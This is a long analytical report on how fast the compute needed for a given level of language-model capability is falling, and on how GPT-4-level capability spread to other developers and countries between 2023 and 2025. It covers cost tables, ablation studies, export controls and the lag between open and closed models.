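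If a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year, a sixfold yearly fall in the operations required becomes a 7.8-fold fall in cost. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $13 million next year and $1.6 million the year after. The table gives the results for other rates, starting with the 1.13-fold rate that would remain after Whitfill's correction.

| Yearly saving in operations | Yearly saving in dollars | Cost after three years of a $100 million run | Years until the cost falls 100-fold |
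|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13-fold | 1.5-fold | $32 million | 12.0 |
| 2-fold | 2.6-fold | $5.7 million | 4.8 |
| 3-fold | 3.9-fold | $1.7 million | 3.4 |
| 6-fold | 7.8-fold | $210,000 | 2.2 |
| 10-fold | 13-fold | $46,000 | 1.8 |

Disagreement about the rate affects costs much more than dates. Between the twofold and tenfold rows, the cost after three years differs by a factor of 125, but the date of a hundredfold fall differs by only three years, because the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the rate. Only a rate close to Whitfill's lowest figure would delay that date by a decade.

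By the same arithmetic, a state that misses out on better chips but still learns every new method loses little time. If the operations required fall sixfold a year, the hundredfold fall takes 2.6 years without better chips, instead of 2.2 with them. If they fall threefold a year, it takes 4.2 years instead of 3.4. Export controls presumably delay a state more by limiting how many chips it can get and raising their price than by denying it better ones.

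The bottom row is hard to believe for a model trained without learning from a stronger one. If the requirement fell tenfold a year for three years, the compute needed for a GPT-4-level model would drop from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 2.1 × 10^22, about a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. These figures also cover only a single successful training run. A developer needs more compute for experiments, failed runs and running the finished model, and the price of running a model is falling at its own rate.

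### Pretraining loss at the frontier in 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's own figures, giving outsiders their first long record of pretraining progress inside a leading company. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

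*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual relation between loss and compute, each further reduction takes more compute than the last, so one would expect the decline to slow.

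The steep line may show OpenAI catching up with where it would otherwise have been. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved that problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing capacity it had not yet exploited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz also passes on two doubts about the measurements. OpenAI switched to a different way of dividing text into tokens with GPT-4o, which the figures may not correct for, and the test sample is small. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the acceleration is probably real.

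Even a real acceleration would not show that the compute required for a fixed level of ability is falling at the same pace. The record tracks loss across successive OpenAI models, and the company keeps most of their training compute secret. Loss could fall steeply only because OpenAI used more compute, which would not help a mid-tier state. Such a state would benefit greatly if a new model matched the previous one's loss with a tenth of the compute, but the record would show no progress. Telling these cases apart would require the training compute for each model.

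Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the same effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models that were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent.

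Ivanov's result matters for a state that builds on a downloaded model, because better methods of later training could keep improving that model's performance even if the state never does any pretraining. But the models in Ivanov's sample came from companies with the skill and compute for later training, so a state new to it would probably improve its model more slowly.

### Whether gains inside closed laboratories reach anyone else

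OpenAI published its results but not the methods behind them. A competitor learns from the loss record that large improvements are possible and roughly when OpenAI found them. This helps somewhat in deciding where to look, but the competitor still has to find the improvements itself.

Progress in public methods is a better guide to what outsiders can use. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement worked mostly independently. If the savings multiply, the compute needed fell 44-fold in six years,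 or 1.9-fold a year.

That is much slower than sixfold. The comparison isn't exact, since Patel and Han left out later training and did not study synthetic data. Their largest runs were also two million times smaller than GPT-4's. They suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which can learn from almost any data. But they think newer model designs matter most in large runs, because they keep the training from breaking down. So the public rate at GPT-4's scale could be higher or lower than 1.9-fold.

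Data and algorithms also spread in different ways. Anyone can download a public dataset such as UltraFineWeb and benefit from its filtering without knowing how to build the filter. A leading company's private data is harder to obtain. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI. An engineer who changes jobs can remember an algorithmic trick but not a whole dataset. If most of the closed companies' advantage lies in data, outsiders will gain it mainly through theft or by distilling the finished models.

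The small American company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The run took about half of GPT-3's training compute and cost around $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200 systems. So a company without a giant cluster can discover, on its own, far more efficient methods than those behind the leading open-weight models. Russia and Iran could in principle do the same, but this is one company's success after years of work, and it would help them directly only if they learned how Magic did it.

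Theft could close the gap more suddenly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers what would happen if companies agreed not to train models below a certain loss but continued their research. They would accumulate unused methods, which someone could leak or steal. A mid-tier state that obtained these methods through a spy would gain several years of reductions in required compute at once, though it would still need enough chips and engineers to use them.

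If a state trains a model from scratch, without theft or distillation, the compute it needs will probably fall two- to threefold a year, not sixfold or more. At two- to threefold a year, a hundredfold fall would take 4.2 to 6.6 years, assuming chips don't improve.

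## Experiments on whether efficiency gains help developers with little compute

A single yearly rate of progress applies to every developer only if better methods save the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size. If some methods save far more in large runs than in small ones, a state with a small cluster may see much less progress than the trend suggests. This is hard to check from records of published models, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. Several groups have therefore trained small models and changed one thing at a time.

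The most detailed of these studies is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), from the same MIT group as *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. It tried to identify which innovations produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

### Removing one innovation at a time

The experiments started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Each test replaced one component with an older or rival version and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the models could reach.

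Most components made little difference. Moving the step that rescales the network's internal values to keep training stable reduced the compute needed the most, by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with the older SGD. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) by 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training changed the result by less than 5 percent.

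The savings also overlapped. Before the Transformer, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss, but the measured figure was 7.9. For the changes made since the first Transformers, the separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing changes separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

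The savings that Patel and Han measured overlap in the same way. Multiplying the separate gains from data and from training recipes gives 1.9-fold a year, but when they changed both together, the gain was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. So a state that adopts published methods one after another should expect to save less than the product of their advertised savings.

Gundlach and colleagues could not test some innovations at this size, so they took estimates of the efficiency gains from other papers: about twofold for mixture-of-experts designs with few active parameters, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total gain is only about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

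### Savings that grow with scale

To look for the missing factor, they trained LSTMs and Transformers in many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss L that each design reached with training compute C:

Transformer: L = 86.2 × C^(−0.093) + 1.9

LSTM: L = 39.7 × C^(−0.067) + 1.9

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens. An early Transformer without the later components had a scaling exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, which suggests that those components save about the same share of compute in large runs as in small ones.

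The saving can therefore vary with scale. If the old method needs C operations to reach some loss, the new method needs C / f(C), where f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. f is constant for a scale-independent innovation and changes with C for a scale-dependent one. On the fitted curves, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, but 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

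The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that models and datasets should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older advice wastes, using a formula instead of an experiment. They found almost no waste at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and a factor of about 60 at GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25. It is unclear how many developers followed the older advice closely.

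The paper then extends the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for 2023 training budgets. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the change in allocation by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. Because the gains multiply, the paper compares them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total.

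The total is uncertain because it is extrapolated from small experiments. All of the final runs fitted into three days on eight V100s, chips from 2017, and the largest LSTM run used roughly 10^17 FLOP. The extrapolation therefore covers about five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI objects that the scale-dependence might itself change over that range. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. A forum comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, quotes a total of 6,930-fold from the paper's first version, so revision alone halved the figure. The share from scale-dependent changes fell only from 89 to 88 percent.

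The 352-fold figure also depends on the choice of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer design of the kind available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a modernised relative of the LSTM reaches a lower training loss than a Transformer for the same compute. The figure therefore compares Transformers with an old design that developers would have improved over a decade in which budgets grew a millionfold.

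### Who gets the larger saving

Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, all the innovations together may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

This is right if each developer trains the best model it can with the compute it has. But for a state that wants one particular capability, the saving depends on the performance it aims for, not on how much compute it has. Suppose a new method halves the compute for a model that used to take 10^22 FLOP, and cuts the compute for a GPT-4-level model by a factor of 20, from 2.1 × 10^25 to about 10^24. A state with access to 10^24 FLOP, or about 80 H100s running for a year, gets the whole 20-fold saving. A state with only 10^23 FLOP still can't train a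 GPT-4-level model, and it saves less on the weaker models it can train.

Scale-dependent methods also narrow the compute gap between easy and hard capabilities. On the fitted curves, two levels of loss that are 100-fold apart in compute for an LSTM are only about 28-fold apart for a Transformer, since 100^(0.067/0.093) is about 28. The leader still gains more performance from its larger budget, but a follower with a fixed target needs a smaller proportional increase in compute to get from a model it can already train to the one it wants.

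The two big savings are mostly in the past, which limits how much such a state can still gain from them. GPT-4 was itself a Transformer, so the estimate of its training compute already includes the benefit of abandoning LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues use a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models to show how much the starting point matters. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all compared with ordinary Transformers, because the paper assumes that a mixture of experts always gives the same twofold saving over them. A rate measured from 2012 therefore can't simply be projected forward from GPT-4.

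The savings from newer innovations may also depend on scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute, and predicts a more than sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP for a design that activates about 3 percent of its experts at a time. If this prediction is right, a state that trains a GPT-4-level model with published designs could save much more than the twofold that Gundlach and colleagues assume.

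Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers a developer whose compute can't grow. Using the first version of the MIT figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency at a fixed 10^18 FLOP doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with about every seven months when compute grew as it did historically. Almost all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to Transformers. Forethought concludes that a fixed cap on training runs would remain effective for longer than the usual trend of threefold yearly efficiency gains implies. The same reasoning applies to a state that can't import more chips, at least while it relies on models it trains itself.

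### Savings that shrink with scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether restricting hardware would stop progress. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a great deal at high compute but helps little or even hurts at low compute. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts designs by a factor of 7 to 11, and they class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations they reviewed each reduced it by less than a factor of two.

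The upper figure for mixture-of-experts designs comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. The two companies also used different data and differed in several other methods, as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison is weak evidence of any one innovation's effect.

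Their own experiments used small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and compared how quickly the modified and unmodified models reached the same loss. In the table, a value of 2 would mean that the modified model needed half as many steps, and a value below 1 means that the change made training less efficient.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
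|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention reorders a calculation so that the chip moves less data, which saves time but does not reduce the number of operations. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Multi-query and sparse attention simplify the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues class them as compute-dependent because they harmed the larger model less than the smaller one.

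The results fit the two categories poorly. Together, the three supposedly compute-independent changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in one about twice the size. Neither compute-dependent change had a measured gain above 1. Yet both finished the larger test with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition, so those two figures are doubtful. The experiment shows that small models can improve without more compute, but it used only two model sizes and training runs a twelfth of the usual length, so it doesn't show how the savings change at GPT-4's scale.

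*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025), a larger study, found a similar decline. It compared ten optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters, after tuning each one carefully. The best reduced compute 1.4-fold relative to AdamW in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion. So some innovations help small developers most, and a state that tests them only on small models could use them in a large training run and gain almost nothing. Leading companies have the same problem. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

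### Finding new methods on little hardware

A state can use published methods without repeating the research, but it has to find unpublished ones itself. In the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, expects hardware controls to slow the discovery of the most valuable methods, because those methods may look useless in small tests. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs take place at the largest scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s.

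*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible for a team limited to the total compute used to train GPT-2, and about half for a team limited to eight H100s. Nine took a negligible number of operations, although several of those needed many chips at once because they were methods for spreading training over a large cluster.

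The two innovations behind most of the gain in the MIT study took very different amounts of compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10^23 FLOP, 2,600 times as much. The Transformer shows that a team with very little hardware can discover a method whose benefits depend strongly on scale, as long as it helps somewhat at small scale. An error in dividing compute between model size and training data is much harder to notice at 10^19 FLOP, where it makes almost no difference.

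Even the discoveries that took more compute were well within reach of a mid-tier state. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to develop. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier for GPT-4, 50 H100s could supply that much compute in three months. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware for current research.

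That conclusion may be too strong. Published papers leave out many failed experiments, and later teams often use much more compute to confirm that a method works at scale. The catalogue also counts a minor adjustment the same as the Transformer, and it omits methods that companies have kept secret. Requirements are rising as well. Total compute grew 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount, and Barnett's trend puts a typical innovation in 2028 at 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. However, researchers who are short of compute would probably waste less of it.

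None of the 36 innovations came from Russia or Iran. Developers tend to cite their own colleagues' work, which biases the list towards America and China, but experiments that need little compute evidently haven't been enough to produce a visible contribution from Russia or Iran.

### Real models, data and later training

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that the compute needed for modest performance fell quickly. This is evidence against the idea that small developers gained little from progress. The compute needed to score 15 percent, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when smaller ones were included. At the frontier, however, more compute explained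 80 to 90 percent of performance.

Much of that fall would not help a state starting from nothing. The 50-fold decline ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, and the compute figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Mertens and colleagues also attribute about as much of the improvement to company-specific methods as to progress shared by all developers.

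The same data allow a rough test of whether efficiency gains depend on scale. If newer methods saved more in larger runs, extra compute should improve newer models more than it improved older ones. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence, because the compute figures for the biggest closed models are outsiders' guesses, but it is consistent with the idea that the major efficiency gains that depend on scale came before 2023.

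The programmer Andrej Karpathy, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, reports that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. If hardware accounts for 1.3-fold of that, methods account for about 1.9-fold. This is faster than the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured in smaller runs. Savings that grow with scale could explain the difference, but so could the different kinds of improvement the two tests counted.

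The largest omission from the MIT experiments is the gain from choosing better text, which they could not measure because they used the same text throughout. This gain may well favour small developers. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning are probably scale-dependent, because it can only reinforce successes, and small models rarely succeed at difficult tasks. For a state that trains from scratch, this would be another reason a small budget produces disappointing results. A state that downloads a strong open-weight model avoids the problem, because someone else has already paid for the pretraining that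 makes early successes possible.

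## How GPT-4-level capability spread between 2023 and 2025

For almost a year after GPT-4's release, no company outside OpenAI had a model as good. During 2024, companies in three countries matched it, several published their models' weights, and by December a comparable model could run on a gaming PC. This record reflects all the methods that competent developers could combine, whereas controlled experiments measure one method at a time. Most of these developers had plenty of chips, however, so a mid-tier state would probably have taken longer to train such a model, though it could probably have downloaded one just as quickly.

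### The record

OpenAI changed GPT-4 after its release. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, the March 2023 version gets 126.0 on the capabilities index and the June 2023 version gets 121.8. The table uses the March version as the standard and lists the main models that scored higher or at most half a point lower. All the scores are uncertain by several points.

| Model | Developer | Country | Released | Months after GPT-4 | Score | Training FLOP | Weights |
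|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | US | March 2023 | – | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10^25 | closed |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | US | February 2024 | 11 | 127.8 | unknown | closed |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | US | March 2024 | 12 | 127.0 | unknown | closed |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | China | June 2024 | 15 | 125.7 | 3.0 × 10^24 | open |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | US | July 2024 | 16 | 129.1 | 3.8 × 10^25 | open, some restrictions |
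| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | France | July 2024 | 16 | 127.6 | 2.1 × 10^25 | open, non-commercial |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | China | September 2024 | 18 | 129.4 | 7.8 × 10^24 | open |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | December 2024 | 21 | 131.2 | 9.3 × 10^23 | open |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China | December 2024 | 21 | 133.1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | open, some restrictions |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | US | March 2025 | 24 | 131.1 | 2.3 × 10^24 | open, some restrictions |

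The date when other models matched GPT-4 depends on the standard used. The first downloadable model to match the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, seven weeks before Qwen2-72B. Judging models by a single test can shift the date much further. The June version scored 31 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing gets 25 percent. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35 percent in July 2023, so GPT-4's lead on that test lasted about a month. On the index, however, Claude 2 is more than six points below the original GPT-4.

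Other standards give later dates. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, averaged four tests from the period, covering school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and general knowledge. On that average, DeepSeek-V3 was the first open model to match OpenAI's GPT-4o, seven months after GPT-4o's release. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1-405B matched GPT-4o two months after its release.

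### How much compute the followers used

The companies that followed OpenAI used very different amounts of compute. Mistral used about as much as OpenAI had for GPT-4 and got about the same score 16 months later. Meta used almost twice as much as OpenAI and scored three points higher. Alibaba used a seventh of GPT-4's compute, and Microsoft used less than a twentieth.

The training compute needed for GPT-4-level capability fell 4.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B, and 5.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Phi-4. Both rates are close to the sixfold central estimate of Ho and colleagues, and well above the two- to threefold that a state training models on its own can probably expect. But Qwen2-72B and Phi-4 used the least compute of many attempts, and the figure for GPT-4's compute is only a rough estimate. Microsoft also trained Phi-4 partly on text that OpenAI's models had written, so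 some of its ability came from training that OpenAI had already done.

The French company Mistral is a better guide to what a smaller country can do. Its first attempt, Mistral Large, used about half of GPT-4's compute in February 2024 and scored 121.1. Mistral Large 2 reached GPT-4's level with no visible saving in compute. Mistral Small 3, released in January 2025, took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of GPT-4's compute. It scored 46 percent on GPQA Diamond and tied with the June version of GPT-4 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Mistral is a capable company, but it did not get these savings automatically, and it took until almost two years after GPT-4 to achieve them.

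### DeepSeek-V3's final run and its cost

DeepSeek-V3 attracted the most attention because DeepSeek had trained it under American export controls and published how little compute it used. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Under the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total.

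DeepSeek's training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*, so the run would have taken about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $5.6 million. Willison quoted a comment at the time that a model this good was supposed to need around 16,000 GPUs.

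Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and scores four points lower on the index. The chips ran at almost the same speed, about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip for DeepSeek and 3.4 × 10^14 for Meta, based on dividing each model's compute by its GPU-hours. The two training sets were also about the same size. Nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours therefore comes from the number of active parameters, since Llama uses all 405 billion for every token and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion.

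That explains why the run was cheap. Josephson attributes the model's strong performance to DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, its more compact attention mechanism and mixed-precision training, which does some of the arithmetic with less exact numbers. Better data may also have contributed.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that much of the public reaction missed this caveat. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of obtaining data.

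DeepSeek's earlier models give a minimum for the missing compute. The company trained a 67-billion-parameter model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, then tested V3's main design features in DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Together, those two runs used more than half as much compute as V3, not counting the experiments that DeepSeek didn't release as models.

The rental price is also misleading for a sanctioned state, which may not be able to rent 2,048 such chips from anyone. If it had to buy them at, say, $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $61 million, although it could use them again for later models. It would also need people who could optimise how the chips work together, which Interconnects estimated only three to five other laboratories in the world had done well.

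### Who trained from scratch and who adapted

Judging by Epoch AI's index, France is the only country outside the United States and China that clearly trained a GPT-4-level model from scratch. South Korea is probably a second, though the evidence comes from only one test. LG's EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025 with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, more than twice GPT-4's score. Canada may also qualify because of Cohere, but Cohere's models have no index score. Britain would count too if it shared credit for Google DeepMind's Gemini, which Epoch AI has at times listed as both American and British.

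The United Arab Emirates shows that money and an early start are not enough to reach GPT-4-level capability. Its Falcon-40B came out in the same month as GPT-4 and scores 103.5, more than 20 points below GPT-4. Falcon3 10B, a later and smaller model, scored 44 percent on the MMLU-Pro exam in December 2024, lower than Claude 2, which was released 17 months earlier.

By a generous count, therefore, about four mid-tier states reached GPT-4-level capability in two and a half years. France, South Korea, Canada and Britain could all buy Nvidia's chips legally, so their results don't show what a country under sanctions can do. China is a closer comparison, but it had far more chips and engineers than Russia or Iran.

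Many more developers started from someone else's weights, and their results depended mainly on the model they started from. Britain's Stability AI trained Llama 2-70B further to make Stable Beluga 2, which raised the index score from 113.1 to 116.4, still almost ten points below GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, released in September 2024, was a much better base. It scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, which was already better than GPT-4. DeepSeek trained it on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1, and reached 62 percent in January 2025. In the same month, a team from Stanford and other American institutions reached 60 percent with s1-32B, also built on Qwen.

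A state that only wanted to run a GPT-4-level model had to wait 15 months, until Alibaba released Qwen2-72B for anyone to download.

### From data centre to graphics card

The first GPT-4-level model to fit on one consumer graphics card arrived between April and December 2024, depending on the test. On GPQA Diamond, it was Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, which scored 33 percent in April. On LMArena, it was Google's Gemma 2 27B in June, rated 1,286 against 1,275 for the June version of GPT-4. On the index, it was Phi-4 in December.

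Phi-4 is the clearest example of how much the comparison with GPT-4 depends on the test. It has 15 billion parameters and scored 57.5 percent on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, nearly double GPT-4's result. But its rating on LMArena, where people choose the answer they prefer, was 1,258, below GPT-4's. Gemma 3 27B is the safest example of a smaller model overtaking GPT-4, because it scores higher on all three measures. It came out in March 2025, two years after GPT-4, and has 27 billion parameters, while Epoch AI lists GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion.

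The capabilities of later frontier models reached home computers sooner. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

### The lag since then

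In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated that since January 2023 the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. In the first five months of 2026, the average gap was four months, or 8 points.

The three-month lag is much shorter than the 15 months open models took to match GPT-4, partly because later open models caught up faster and partly because the method is lenient. In the 2026 analysis, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every score. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leading model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. Because GPT-4's score is so uncertain, a noticeably weaker model could pass that test. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag rose from four months to six.

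Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Meta's Llama models probably explain part of the difference between the Chinese and open-weight averages. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that Chinese open models were notably further behind than open models in general until Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and about equally far behind afterwards.

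Researchers disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the record into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. DeepSeek's updated R1 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the next era, which began with models that could work reliably as agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

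Both can be true, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long others took to match one early model, while the leaders keep releasing better ones. In the third of the study's three eras, the two leading American companies released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first. But three eras are too few to establish a trend, especially when analysts choose the boundaries afterwards. It seems safer to conclude that the gap has stayed within a few months since 2024 and may have widened slightly.

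### Why the true lag is probably longer

*How far behind are open models* checks how much tuning for benchmarks affects open models' lag behind closed ones. Using about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks, it measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score level. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

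Flaws in testing may explain some of the difference. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' technical faults can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the material in one private mathematics benchmark, which could make closed models look better. Still, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about seven months for a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven for cyber capabilities, both longer than the general average. A downloaded model probably trails closed models by closer to eight months than four in unfamiliar work.

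Public comparisons also miss models that companies have finished but not released. OpenAI finished GPT-4's training 218 days before releasing the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Qwen2-72B was 22 months behind GPT-4 if the gap is counted from the end of training, instead of 15 months from release. Private testing of that length extends the critical period in which governments can prepare. A state trying to keep up with its rivals' best tools would be further behind than the public record suggests.

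Measuring a lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Because the frontier has advanced faster since September 2024, a six-month lag now corresponds to 7 points on the index, up from 3. In July 2024, the French company Mistral's Large 2 was about five months and 2.4 points behind the best model. In May 2025, its Medium 3 was some eight months and nearly 12 points behind. France had kept training better models and had fallen only about three months further behind, but the gap in ability had grown fivefold.

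## Tests of dangerous capabilities in models anyone can download

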